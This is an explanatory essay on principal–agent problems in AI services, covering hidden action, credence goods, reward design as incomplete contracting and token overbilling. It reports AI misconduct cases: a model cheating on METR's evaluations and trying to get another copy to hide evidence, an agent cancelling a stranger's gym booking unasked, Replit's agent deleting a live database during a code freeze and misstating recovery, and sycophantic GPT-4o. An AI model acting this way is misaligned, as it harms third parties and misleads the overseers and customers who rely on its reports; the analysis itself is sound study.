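# Principal–agent problems in AI services: hidden action, hidden information and the limits of market competition

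## What is a principal–agent problem, and who acts for whom in an AI service?

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose interests differ from the principal's and whose conduct the principal cannot fully observe. Employers face the problem with employees, shareholders with managers, and car owners with mechanics. Lawyers have worked on it for centuries under agency law, and economists have built formal theories of it since the 1970s.

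The problem also arises when a customer asks an AI service to translate a letter, write a program or prepare a tax return. Most such services use a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. Many build the model into an AI agent, software that plans a task, uses tools such as a web browser, and carries out many steps with little supervision. Economists use "agent" for anyone who acts for a principal, so the software is always called an "AI agent" here.

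People delegate because the agent is cheaper, faster or more skilled than they are, and these same advantages make the agent hard to supervise. As Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a principal who kept close control would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

### Hidden action and hidden information

Delegation goes wrong when the two sides have conflicting interests and one knows something the other doesn't. A car owner would not need to watch a mechanic who wanted exactly what the owner wanted, and could refuse to pay for bad work if they understood everything the mechanic did.

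In a hidden action problem, the agent takes steps after the deal that the principal cannot observe. This is also called moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a householder with fire cover may take less care to prevent fires. Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into the economics of medical care in the 1960s, and Bengt Holmström analysed it mathematically in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). An everyday example is a mechanic who skimps on a repair. Similarly, a company that sells an AI research assistant might quietly limit how many documents the software reads before it answers, and the customer would still receive a fluent report.

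*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine. If the miner works hard, he makes a $2,000 find with probability 2/3 and a $500 find with probability 1/3. If he idles, those probabilities are swapped. The owner sees the gold but not the effort. On a fixed wage the miner gains nothing by working hard, so he idles, and the expected find is $1,000. If the owner offers a $100 bonus only for a $2,000 find, hard work raises the miner's expected bonus from about $33 to about $67, so he will work hard if the effort costs him no more than about $33. The owner's expected profit then rises to about $1,433.

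The bonus works, but the owner pays more than the effort costs the miner. If the effort costs the miner $33, an owner who could watch him would pay him that much for hard work and keep about $1,467. An owner who cannot watch pays him $67 on average, about $34 more than his effort costs. Economists call this extra money an agency rent, which is what an agent earns above its costs because the principal cannot observe its conduct.

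Hidden information means that the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not, often before they make a deal. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses the example of a used car, whose seller knows its faults while the buyer sees only its exterior. A firm that wants an AI agent to process insurance claims is in a similar position. The seller has tested the product and knows where it fails, while the firm relies on published test scores, which can be a poor guide to performance on real jobs. Akerlof showed that buyers' ignorance can drive good sellers out of a market, which is called adverse selection.

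The comparison with a used car is limited because AI companies do not fully understand their own products. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe the inner workings of these models as still largely mysterious. Where neither the company nor the customer knows how the software will behave, the company has no private information to exploit.

*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) models both kinds of ignorance together. An agent has a type θ, roughly its ability, and chooses an action a, roughly its effort, at a cost c(θ, a). The job yields a value Z(θ, a), which also depends on luck. The client sees neither θ nor a, so the payment p(Z) can depend only on that value. The client ends up with Z − p(Z), and the agent with p(Z) − c(θ, a). Adverse selection comes from the client's ignorance of θ, and moral hazard from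 ignorance of a.

### What a contract can and cannot name

CORE Econ's *Asymmetric information*, a unit of an open economics textbook, explains that writing the desired conduct into a contract works only if both parties can observe that conduct and a court can verify it. A customer may be able to observe a lapse without being able to prove it. For example, a firm might pay for AI summaries of its supplier contracts. If the service keeps a reliable log of which clauses the software read, and the firm can obtain it, the firm can both see a lapse and prove it. Without the log, an experienced employee may still notice over some months that the summaries have become thinner, but she would struggle to convince a judge that the seller cut corners. If nobody at the firm can tell a good summary from a bad one, the firm cannot even observe the decline.

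A contract is incomplete when it fails to specify, in a way that a court can enforce, everything about the exchange that affects the parties. Practically all contracts are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the agreement does not include these exceptions. Contracts have such gaps because people fail to imagine some contingencies and find others too expensive to write down or enforce.

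Human contracts work even when they are incomplete, largely because courts, custom and informal promises fill the gaps. Courts supply terms that the parties left out. A pea farmer knows from custom what "peas" means. In what economists call a relational contract, the parties enforce informal promises themselves, chiefly by threatening to end a valuable relationship. This threat works without a judge, but only if the customer notices when the other side has broken its promise.

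### Services that the buyer cannot judge

Clients of many services do not learn what the job was worth, although the model of Zhang and colleagues assumes that they do. In 1970 Philip Nelson distinguished between search goods, whose quality a buyer can check before paying, and experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns through use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in their 1973 paper *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. The buyer of a credence good cannot judge its quality, or whether it was necessary, even after receiving it. A shirt is a search good, and a restaurant meal is an experience good. Surgery is often a credence good, since a patient who feels well afterwards does not know whether he would have recovered without it.

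These categories overlap, and AI services range across all three. A buyer can check a service's price and advertised features before buying, so these are search qualities. A translation into her own language is mostly an experience good, because she can read it and see whether it makes sense. But she cannot judge whether it is faithful to a Japanese original that she cannot read, so its faithfulness is a credence quality.

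Buyers can likewise check some qualities of code but not others. A shopkeeper who has an AI agent build a booking website can see that the page takes bookings, but not whether it stores his customers' passwords safely. A professional programmer could find out, if she had the time. But a service also behaves like a credence good when checking it isn't worth the time or expense, and AI agents can produce work much faster than anyone can read it.

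Financial advice is especially hard for a client to judge. The result arrives years later and depends partly on market luck, and the client never learns what different advice would have earned.

Much of the current growth of AI is in credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) lists financial, medical and legal services among the prominent examples, and notes that language models already give financial, medical and tax advice. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes rapid adoption of AI across the major credence goods domains. Sellers of these services can do too little, do more than the customer needs, or bill for work they never did, and the customer may still be satisfied.

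### The chain from customer to model

A car owner deals with one mechanic, but the customer of an AI service often depends on a chain of companies. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes companies that build their own models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from companies that adapt other firms' models to a particular use, such as Harvey and Sierra. A provider is a company that runs the model and earns money from the service. A deployer is a company that builds a product on a provider's model and sells it to customers.

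Suppose a small business asks a deployer's tax assistant a question. The deployer's software adds instructions, which the customer normally does not see, and sends the request to the provider, which runs it on a model. The model may hand parts of the task to other AI agents. AutoGPT, an early AI agent from 2023, could already do this. At each step one party delegates and another acts, so the deployer is both the customer's agent and the provider's principal. An honest deployer can therefore sell bad work without knowing it if the provider has given the deployer less than it paid for.

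Rauba and colleagues find three further obstacles to observation between the AI agents at the bottom of the chain. Each agent works from a limited stretch of text, its context window, which the software supervising it does not automatically share. The agent's behaviour also depends on many numerical parameters that even specialists find hard to interpret. Finally, the supervisor may not see the agent's reasoning, or may see only an explanation produced afterwards.

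All this makes it uncertain whose agent the software is. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American common law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the persons who use it, not as an agent. Legal responsibility therefore falls on people and companies, but this does not settle which of them the program serves. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, observe that end-users rarely program or deploy the AI agents that supposedly act for them. They use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests the software may also serve. Much depends on who supplies the software. Shahidi and colleagues contrast an AI agent that the customer brings to a shopping site with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the site lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes.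 The borrowed agent is more convenient, but the site can use it to steer purchases.

### Profit and unintended aims

An AI service can depart from its customer's interest for two different reasons, both of which Zhang and colleagues mention. One is that a company profits from it. Many providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word), so they earn more from a needlessly long answer than from a short one. This is an ordinary conflict between buyer and seller, carried out through software.

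The other reason is that training can give a model aims that nobody chose. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. The system learned to circle endlessly around targets that gave points instead of finishing the race, which benefited nobody at OpenAI. Hadfield and Koh cite another case, in which researchers trained a language model to write code with security holes. The model later suggested that a user with marital troubles try hiring an assassin.

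Researchers disagree about how far current models pursue aims of their own. In 2025, Kolt found limited but growing evidence of self-interested AI agents. A year later, Rauba and colleagues called the evidence extensive, citing experiments in which models deceived people or resisted replacement. Many of these experiments took place in simulated settings, which may or may not resemble ordinary commercial use. Kolt also notes that a good deal of bad AI work happens simply because the software is not competent to do the job.

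The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. A company that profits from padding its answers already knows how to stop, so it needs a reason to do so. If a company's model has picked up an unwanted aim, the company may have every reason to remove it but not know how. The two problems can also combine. If training on human ratings teaches a model to flatter, and flattered customers stay longer, the company has little reason to fix a fault it did not plan.

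### Training as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that economists already have a theory of unintended aims. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does in each situation. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An ideal reward function would score every action correctly in every possible situation. Its counterpart in economics is the complete contingent contract, which would set the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world.

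Designers fall short of the ideal reward for much the same reasons that parties fall short of the ideal contract. They cannot think of every case, and engineering a fuller reward costs money. They also cannot put some goals into a reward with known techniques, just as a contract cannot include conduct that no court could verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models and adds that human values are hard to translate into scores, regardless of the number of cases. Developers often train a language model towards answers that human evaluators would probably rate highly, but a high rating is only a stand-in for a good answer. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents optimise, as economists like to assume people do, but "we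 cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

The comparison helps explain why the gaps exist, but it is less useful for closing them, because a model does not work for pay. The miner works harder for a bonus because he wants money and dislikes effort. Shahidi and colleagues note that an AI agent gets no utility from money, and Hadfield and Koh point out that it need not dislike work either, so designers could in principle train it not to shirk. The model's "reward" is a training signal that shaped it before the customer arrived, whereas a worker can still gain or lose pay while working. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge part of this difficulty, which is that human agents have their own interests, while a designer sets an AI system's goal and so in principle shares it. They reply that once training has fixed a reward that differs from what people want, the system will act on that reward,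 at people's expense if necessary, and a strategic analysis applies again.

Another difference is that the principal in the comparison is the designer, not the customer. The customer did not write the reward function and usually cannot read or change it. She can give instructions, within limits that the provider and the deployer set, but people put their wishes into words imperfectly. So even a reward function that perfectly captured the designer's aims would protect the customer only as far as those aims included her interests. Kolt notes that for-profit companies build the most advanced AI agents, and that these agents do not by default show users the undivided loyalty that the law expects of a human agent.

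Bonuses, fines and lost customers can influence an AI service only through the companies in its supply chain. These companies can respond by changing prices, instructions or training, if someone outside the company can tell when the work was bad.

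## Why can a good-looking result hide a harmful choice?

Customers usually judge an AI service by its results, because they see little else. But careless work often turns out well by chance, and some harm appears only after the customer has paid. Customers also measure only some parts of a job. And when they ask what happened, the answer often comes from the same software that did the work.

### Chance

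Suppose a firm has an AI agent update its customer database every evening. A careful agent makes a backup first, while a careless one skips it to save time. On most evenings the update works, so the firm finds the same database in the morning either way. It would learn about the missing backup only after an update went wrong, and it never sees what the other agent would have done on the same evening.

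A choice can be bad even though it nearly always turns out well. Suppose a careful AI agent fails visibly on 2% of tasks and a careless one on 5%, each failure costs the customer $1,000, and taking care costs the provider 50 cents a task. Carelessness then costs the customer an average of $30 more per task and saves the provider 50 cents. But a careless agent still succeeds on 95% of tasks, so one success is only weak evidence that the agent is careful. If the customer initially thinks the two kinds of agent are equally likely, a single success lowers the probability that she has the careless one from 50% to 49.2%. Ten successes in a row lower it only to 42%, because a careless agent has a 60% chance of succeeding ten times in a row and a careful agent has an 82% chance.

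A longer record helps, and the customer can use Bayes' rule to work out how long it must be. After each task, she multiplies her odds that the agent is careless by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what she saw if the agent is careless divided by its probability if the agent is careful. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5. A success multiplies them by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969, so it takes about thirty successes to cancel one failure.

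Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A failure adds 0.916 to the log of the odds and a success subtracts 0.0311. If the agent really is careless, the average gain per task is

0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.0311 ≈ 0.0163.

Suppose the customer wants odds of 20 to 1, or about 95% confidence, before she accuses anyone. Starting from even odds, she has to accumulate ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing by 0.0163 gives about 180 tasks. The true average is somewhat higher because the last failure usually carries the odds past 20 to 1. At one task each working day, she would need about nine months; at one a week, three and a half years. By then the agent would have caused about nine failures, compared with about four for a careful agent.

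The number grows quickly as the careless agent's failure rate approaches the careful agent's 2%:

| Careless agent's failure rate | Average evidence per task | Tasks needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0163 | about 180 |
| 4% | 0.0079 | about 380 |
| 3% | 0.0022 | about 1,350 |
| 2.5% | 0.0006 | about 5,100 |

Halving the gap between the two failure rates roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to tell the agents apart, because the evidence in each task shrinks approximately with the square of the gap. A seller who cuts corners only slightly is therefore very hard to catch. An honest seller also has trouble showing that its agent is careful, since a customer of the careful agent needs about 250 tasks to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it is the careful one rather than the one that fails 5% of the time. Because customers learn so slowly, reputation is also a weaker check on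 sellers.

These figures are favourable to the customer because they assume that she knows both failure rates exactly, her tasks are all alike, the provider does not change the model in the meantime, and she notices every failure. If she notices only half of the failures, she sees failure rates of 1% and 2.5%, and needs about 370 tasks instead of 180.

Large customers, however, learn much faster. A firm that sends a thousand similar tasks a day would reach 180 in less than a day, if it can recognise a failure. Small customers could do as well by pooling their records, since 180 people with one task each together have as much evidence as one person with 180. They would need a way to report what happened, and the reports would have to be accurate.

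### Delay

A customer can count only the failures that have already happened. A shopkeeper who has an AI agent build a booking website pays when the site starts taking bookings. If the site stores his customers' passwords unsafely, thieves may not find them for two years. A mistake in a tax return does no harm until the tax office finds it. By then the customer has paid, and may have left a good rating or recommended the service to a friend.

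Any delay before failures appear adds directly to the time a customer needs to judge an agent. Suppose every failure takes a year to appear and a customer delegates one task each working day, or about 250 a year. She would still need the outcomes of about 180 tasks to tell the 5% agent from the 2% agent, and she would have delegated about 430 tasks by the time the last of those outcomes arrived. The provider may well have replaced the model by then, so her findings would apply to a service she can no longer buy.

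The shopkeeper may also struggle to trace the harm back to its cause. In two years, he may have changed his web host, installed new software and hired someone to redesign the site. When the passwords leak, any of these changes could be responsible. A quality he could in theory have judged from experience becomes, in practice, a credence quality.

Delay also affects which corners a seller is likely to cut. A shortcut that breaks the website on the first day loses the seller a customer, but one that breaks it in two years does the seller little or no harm now. A seller who responds to complaints will therefore fix the first kind of fault and may leave the second. The same thing can happen unintentionally in training, because people usually rate a model's answers soon after reading them, so their ratings cannot reflect harm that appears later.

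### Paying for what can be measured

A customer who cannot wait for all the consequences may pay for whatever she can measure now. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom examine the effects of paying this way in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), where they discuss teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. The scores measure something worthwhile, but a teacher who is paid for them has a reason to stop teaching whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity or clear speech.

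In a simple version of their model, an agent divides effort between two activities, t₁ and t₂, at a cost C(t₁, t₂). The principal benefits from both but can measure only t₁, and pays α for each unit of it. The agent raises t₁ until one more unit would cost α. Because t₂ earns nothing, the agent raises it only until one more unit would cost anything. If the two activities compete for the same time or attention, more of t₁ makes t₂ more costly, so a larger bonus for t₁ reduces t₂.

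Suppose a deployer's salaried engineers have ten hours a week for one customer's software. They can spend the hours on passing her tests, which she can measure, or on security, which she can't. For each activity, t hours are worth 100√t dollars to her. If she pays a fixed fee, the deployer has no reason to favour either activity, so it spends five hours on each, as she wishes. The work is then worth about $447 to her.

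Now the customer offers a bonus of $20 for each hour's worth of progress on the tests. Moving an hour from security to the tests costs the deployer nothing and earns it $20, so it moves all five. If h hours of overtime cost it 5h² dollars, it also adds two hours of overtime, the point at which the marginal cost reaches $20. The deployer now works twelve hours instead of ten, and the test results are much better. But the work is worth only about $346 to the customer, and she has paid $240 in bonuses.

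Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed payment can be better than a bonus even when the principal can measure one part of the job well. Their argument assumes that the agent will do some decent work without a bonus. A deployer that worked only when paid by results would give the customer nothing for her fixed fee. The argument also assumes that the activities compete for the agent's effort. If writing better tests also exposed security holes, a bonus for test results could improve both testing and security.

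Software can take this problem further than an employee would, because it may find ways to raise the score without doing even the measured task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

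METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the tests would check.

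METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes raises the estimate beyond 270 hours. METR also tried discarding them, which left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

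Nobody was relying on the code, so no customer suffered. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and METR published its findings. OpenAI had to approve the post first, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions. A business that commissions software has more at stake and usually less access. If it checks only whether the code passes its tests, it would count a stolen answer as a success and might not discover the trick until the code had to handle an unfamiliar input.

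METR's result does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect the rate of cheating, and a test with a hidden answer may encourage tricks that everyday work does not.

### When somebody else pays the price

Some harm isn't measured because it falls on someone who is neither the buyer nor the seller. In April 2026 an Australian named Andrew was using an AI agent to book popular gym classes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* identifies the software as OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found that the gym's booking system accepted reservations well outside the normal window, and it booked classes months ahead.

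Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another gym class, so he asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. According to Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack*, the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. Without Andrew asking it to, the agent sent a cancellation for the person at the top of the list, which moved him from fourth to third. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says he moved to first. Business Today's version is more plausible, since removing one person from a queue moves everyone behind them up by one.

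The agent told Andrew what it had done. He asked it to restore the other member's place, but it could not, and he then had it write to the gym's software supplier about the flaw. IBTimes UK found no sign that anyone told the other member, who was the only person harmed and would have had to rejoin at the back. These reports rest largely on Andrew's own account, and he works for a company that sells AI products.

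Andrew learned of the cancellation only because the agent disclosed it. If the agent had told him only that he was now third, he would probably have assumed that somebody had dropped out, because the waiting list looks the same whether a cancellation is voluntary or forced.

The case also differs from the usual principal–agent problem because the agent's action benefited its principal. A contract that paid the agent for Andrew's position in the queue would have rewarded that action. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described the behaviour as specification gaming, which means technically achieving an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention. Andrew objected when he found out, but a less scrupulous customer might have been delighted, and then nobody in the transaction would have had reason to complain.

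In a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that asking someone to fetch a coffee does not give them permission to trample everyone else at Starbucks. People leave such limits unspoken because other people already know them. The philosopher Iason Gabriel adds in the same report that an action can serve someone's interests without that person having any right to it. Knowing better what Andrew wanted would therefore not be enough to protect the other gym members from a customer who wanted the wrong thing.

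### Reports written by the agent being judged

Andrew's agent gave an honest account of what it had done, but customers cannot count on this. AI agents often end a job by summarizing it, and a busy customer may read the summary instead of checking the work. A summary is evidence of how the work went only if it would have been different had the work gone differently. If an agent writes "all checks passed" whether or not it ran any, the customer cannot learn from that sentence whether the work was checked.

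Concealment can defeat the statistical test described above. Suppose the careless AI agent, which fails on 5% of tasks, hides three of every five failures. The customer then sees it fail on 2% of tasks, the same rate as the careful agent. She cannot distinguish the two agents by their visible failures alone, however many tasks she observes.

A well-known case from July 2025 began with an obvious failure. Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody was supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported, largely from Lemkin's social media posts, that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands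 without authorisation.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. He did not know whether the agent had invented its answer or was unaware of the recovery options. Either way, believing the agent could have made a temporary loss permanent. Replit gained nothing from the error, so this was not a case of a company cheating for profit.

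The Stack, a technology news site, called the affair a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for accepting the model's statement so readily. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and that customers could restore a project with one click. This is a fair reply to the claim that the agent had destroyed months of work. But a customer may never try to restore a project if he asks the product whether he can undo a mistake and it confidently tells him he can't.

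Lemkin bore the harm, which was mostly lost time and a bad fright. He learned of the deletion from the agent, found out whether the data could be recovered by trying it himself, and told everyone else. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced new safeguards, including automatic separation of test databases from live ones. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, also says that the agent fabricated 4,000 user records to cover up the damage. Fortune does not report this, and the claim needs better support to be considered established.

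The agent's output also attributed the deletion to panic after some queries came back empty. This explanation also deserves caution, because the same model generated it after the event and it may have little to do with what caused the deletion.

Accurate reports can also mislead. Huang argues that users give permission for a task, while the software usually asks them to approve individual operations. Each operation may look reasonable even though the whole sequence leads to an outcome the user would never have agreed to. A log could accurately list forty-seven approved steps and still give the user no hint of that outcome, which is what she needed to know.

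Having a second AI system check the first one's account may help, but METR gives a reason not to rely on it entirely. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these attempts. It added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less visibly, because they might have learned to evade detection. A spotless record could therefore come from a well-behaved model or from one that hides its misconduct well.

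### Customers' ratings

Ratings from thousands of customers could reveal small differences in quality that a single customer could not distinguish from chance, but only if customers give better ratings to better work. When the work is advice, they may prefer a service that tells them what they want to hear.

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and that this had helped weaken the signals limiting sycophancy. People who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released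 it anyway.

Sycophancy predates that update and also occurs in other companies' models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. In response to personal questions, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

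The same researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either defended or criticised their conduct. One of these experiments also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other told some participants that a person had written it. In the last experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

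Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the flattering replies changed the ratings, compared with the critical replies. The figures in brackets are the estimated effects in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
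| Imagined quarrel, varying the tone | 804 | 62% higher (2.07) | 28% lower (1.34) |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the supposed author | 801 | 43% higher (1.55) | 21% lower (1.04) |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher (1.03) | 10% lower (0.49) |

Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply significantly changed these two outcomes. The effects were smaller but still present when people discussed their own quarrels, which is the case closest to ordinary use.

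The experiments are important here because of how participants judged the advice. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for the first and last experiments. Participants rated the flattering replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. Their trust in the model was 6% to 9% higher, depending on the experiment and the kind of trust. They also described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

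Chance only slows a customer's learning, and more experience will correct for it. But ratings of this kind can support the wrong conclusion, and collecting more of them only makes that conclusion look more secure. A provider that trained its model on such ratings would reward it for satisfying customers rather than for good judgement, which the ratings don't measure.

The experiments have some weaknesses. In the live conversations, the critical model was told to find the user's behaviour "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done, so participants may have preferred the flattering model partly because they disliked being condemned. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants who felt they were right afterwards may well have been right. And the researchers asked people after one conversation what they would do, but did not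 measure whether they apologised.

Work published in 2026 addresses several of these points, though mostly with changed designs rather than replications. In one part of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal topics for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a group without AI. Participants generally preferred to take their problems to close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The effect is small, but it comes from a fairer comparison and lasted all three weeks. It seemed to come from feeling understood rather than from greater certainty.

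People trust an AI less when its flattery becomes too obvious. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had participants judge replies about conflicts at work and in private life that were critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic or "hyper-sycophantic". Trust and perceived competence rose from critical to neutral or affirmative replies, then fell when replies became sycophantic. The fall seemed smaller in some private conflicts, and in conflicts about personal relationships the most extreme flattery made the AI seem warmer again.

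This result fits the GPT-4o episode, in which users objected to obvious flattery. It also qualifies the conclusions of Cheng and colleagues, who compared only agreement with disagreement. A provider that wanted the highest ratings would avoid gushing praise, but it would still have a reason to avoid criticism, including the criticism a customer most needs.

It is unclear how much any of this advice affects what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI nor the human advisers changed participants' behaviour when it had real rewards attached. The harm from flattery may therefore be smaller than people's stated intentions imply. The result still gives reason to doubt ratings, because people preferred one source of advice even though neither measurably affected their choices.

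Helping customers recognise flattery may not be enough to protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared an unlabelled AI with three versions with different warning labels. The labels changed how people saw the AI but did not meaningfully reduce its influence on them.

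## Can customers check what they are billed for and which model they get?

A customer who can judge an answer perfectly may still be unable to check the bill. A translation reads the same whether or not the provider counted its tokens honestly, and a good answer from a cheap model looks much like a good answer from an expensive one. A company that runs a language model therefore has opportunities for what economists call overcharging (billing for more than it provided), overtreatment (providing more than the customer needs) and undertreatment (providing too little to solve the problem).

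### Billing by the token

Providers commonly charge a fixed price per token, but only the provider sees how the model divided its answer into tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) analyses this as a hidden action problem. In its example, a customer asks for the oldest city in the world, and the model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. The customer sees the same word either way, so they can't detect the overcharge from the answer.

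In their model, the provider's profit on an answer is

U = r(t̃) − c_gen(t) − c_π(t).

Here t is the sequence of tokens that the model generated and t̃ is the sequence that the provider reports. The customer pays r(t̃), generating the answer costs c_gen(t), and working out a false report costs c_π(t), which is zero for an honest provider. By splitting tokens in its report, the provider can raise its revenue without raising the cost of generation.

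Overstating token counts raises a provider's profit by a larger percentage when its margin is thin. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $6 per million generating them. A 1,000-token answer brings in 1 cent and costs 0.6 cents, for a profit of 0.4 cents. If the provider reports 1,100 tokens, and the false report costs it nothing, its profit rises to 0.5 cents, so a 10% overcharge raises profit by 25%. If generation cost $9 per million, the same overcharge would double the profit, from 0.1 to 0.2 cents.

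Misreporting also makes advertised prices hard to compare. A provider that charges half as much per token as its rival but reports twice as many tokens looks cheaper, even though it charges the same for each answer.

Velasco and colleagues argue that a provider might misreport tokens even though doing so would breach its terms of service and put its reputation at risk. They say that companies in other markets have taken such risks, as when carmakers falsified emissions data, and that many small providers have little reputation to lose. This is a reason to take the incentive seriously, but it isn't evidence that any provider misreports tokens, and they do not claim to have caught one.

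### What disclosure achieves

A provider could be required to disclose the probability its model assigned to each possible next token at every step of an answer. Many providers use top-p sampling, which picks each token from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, say 95%. With the disclosed probabilities, a customer could check whether each token on her bill belonged to the permitted set. If "Da" fell outside it at the start of the answer, the model could not have produced the reported sequence, and she would have grounds to contest the bill.

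Disclosure makes life harder for a dishonest provider, which now needs a longer sequence that the model could plausibly have generated. Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest such sequence is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a provider does not need the longest one. It gains from any plausible sequence that is slightly longer than the true one, as long as looking for it costs less than it brings in. The condition for a profit is

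probability that the longer sequence is plausible × extra tokens × price per token > cost of checking.

If a provider could add five tokens to an answer and the result were plausible 60% of the time, it would gain the price of three tokens on average. Misreporting would be profitable if checking plausibility cost the provider less than that.

Velasco and colleagues tested a simple search of this kind on 600 prompts that people had submitted to a public chatbot site. With one of Meta's small open Llama models, the search allowed an overcharge of up to 11.2% when p was 0.99. This fell to 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90, because a lower p shrinks the permitted set and leaves fewer plausible alternatives. After subtracting the cost of checking, misreporting was still profitable across a wide range of profit margins.

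These figures come from a setting fairly favourable to cheating. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to 1.3, and they report success at temperatures above 1, which people use mainly for creative writing. They see no reason why the results would not carry over to proprietary models, but they tested only models whose inner workings are public.

Disclosure also helps only if the disclosed probabilities are true, which a customer who cannot run the model herself has no way to check. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a method that a trusted outsider with access to the real probabilities can use to detect providers that misreport. It caught them after fewer than about 70 answers, with at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider.

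### Paying by the character

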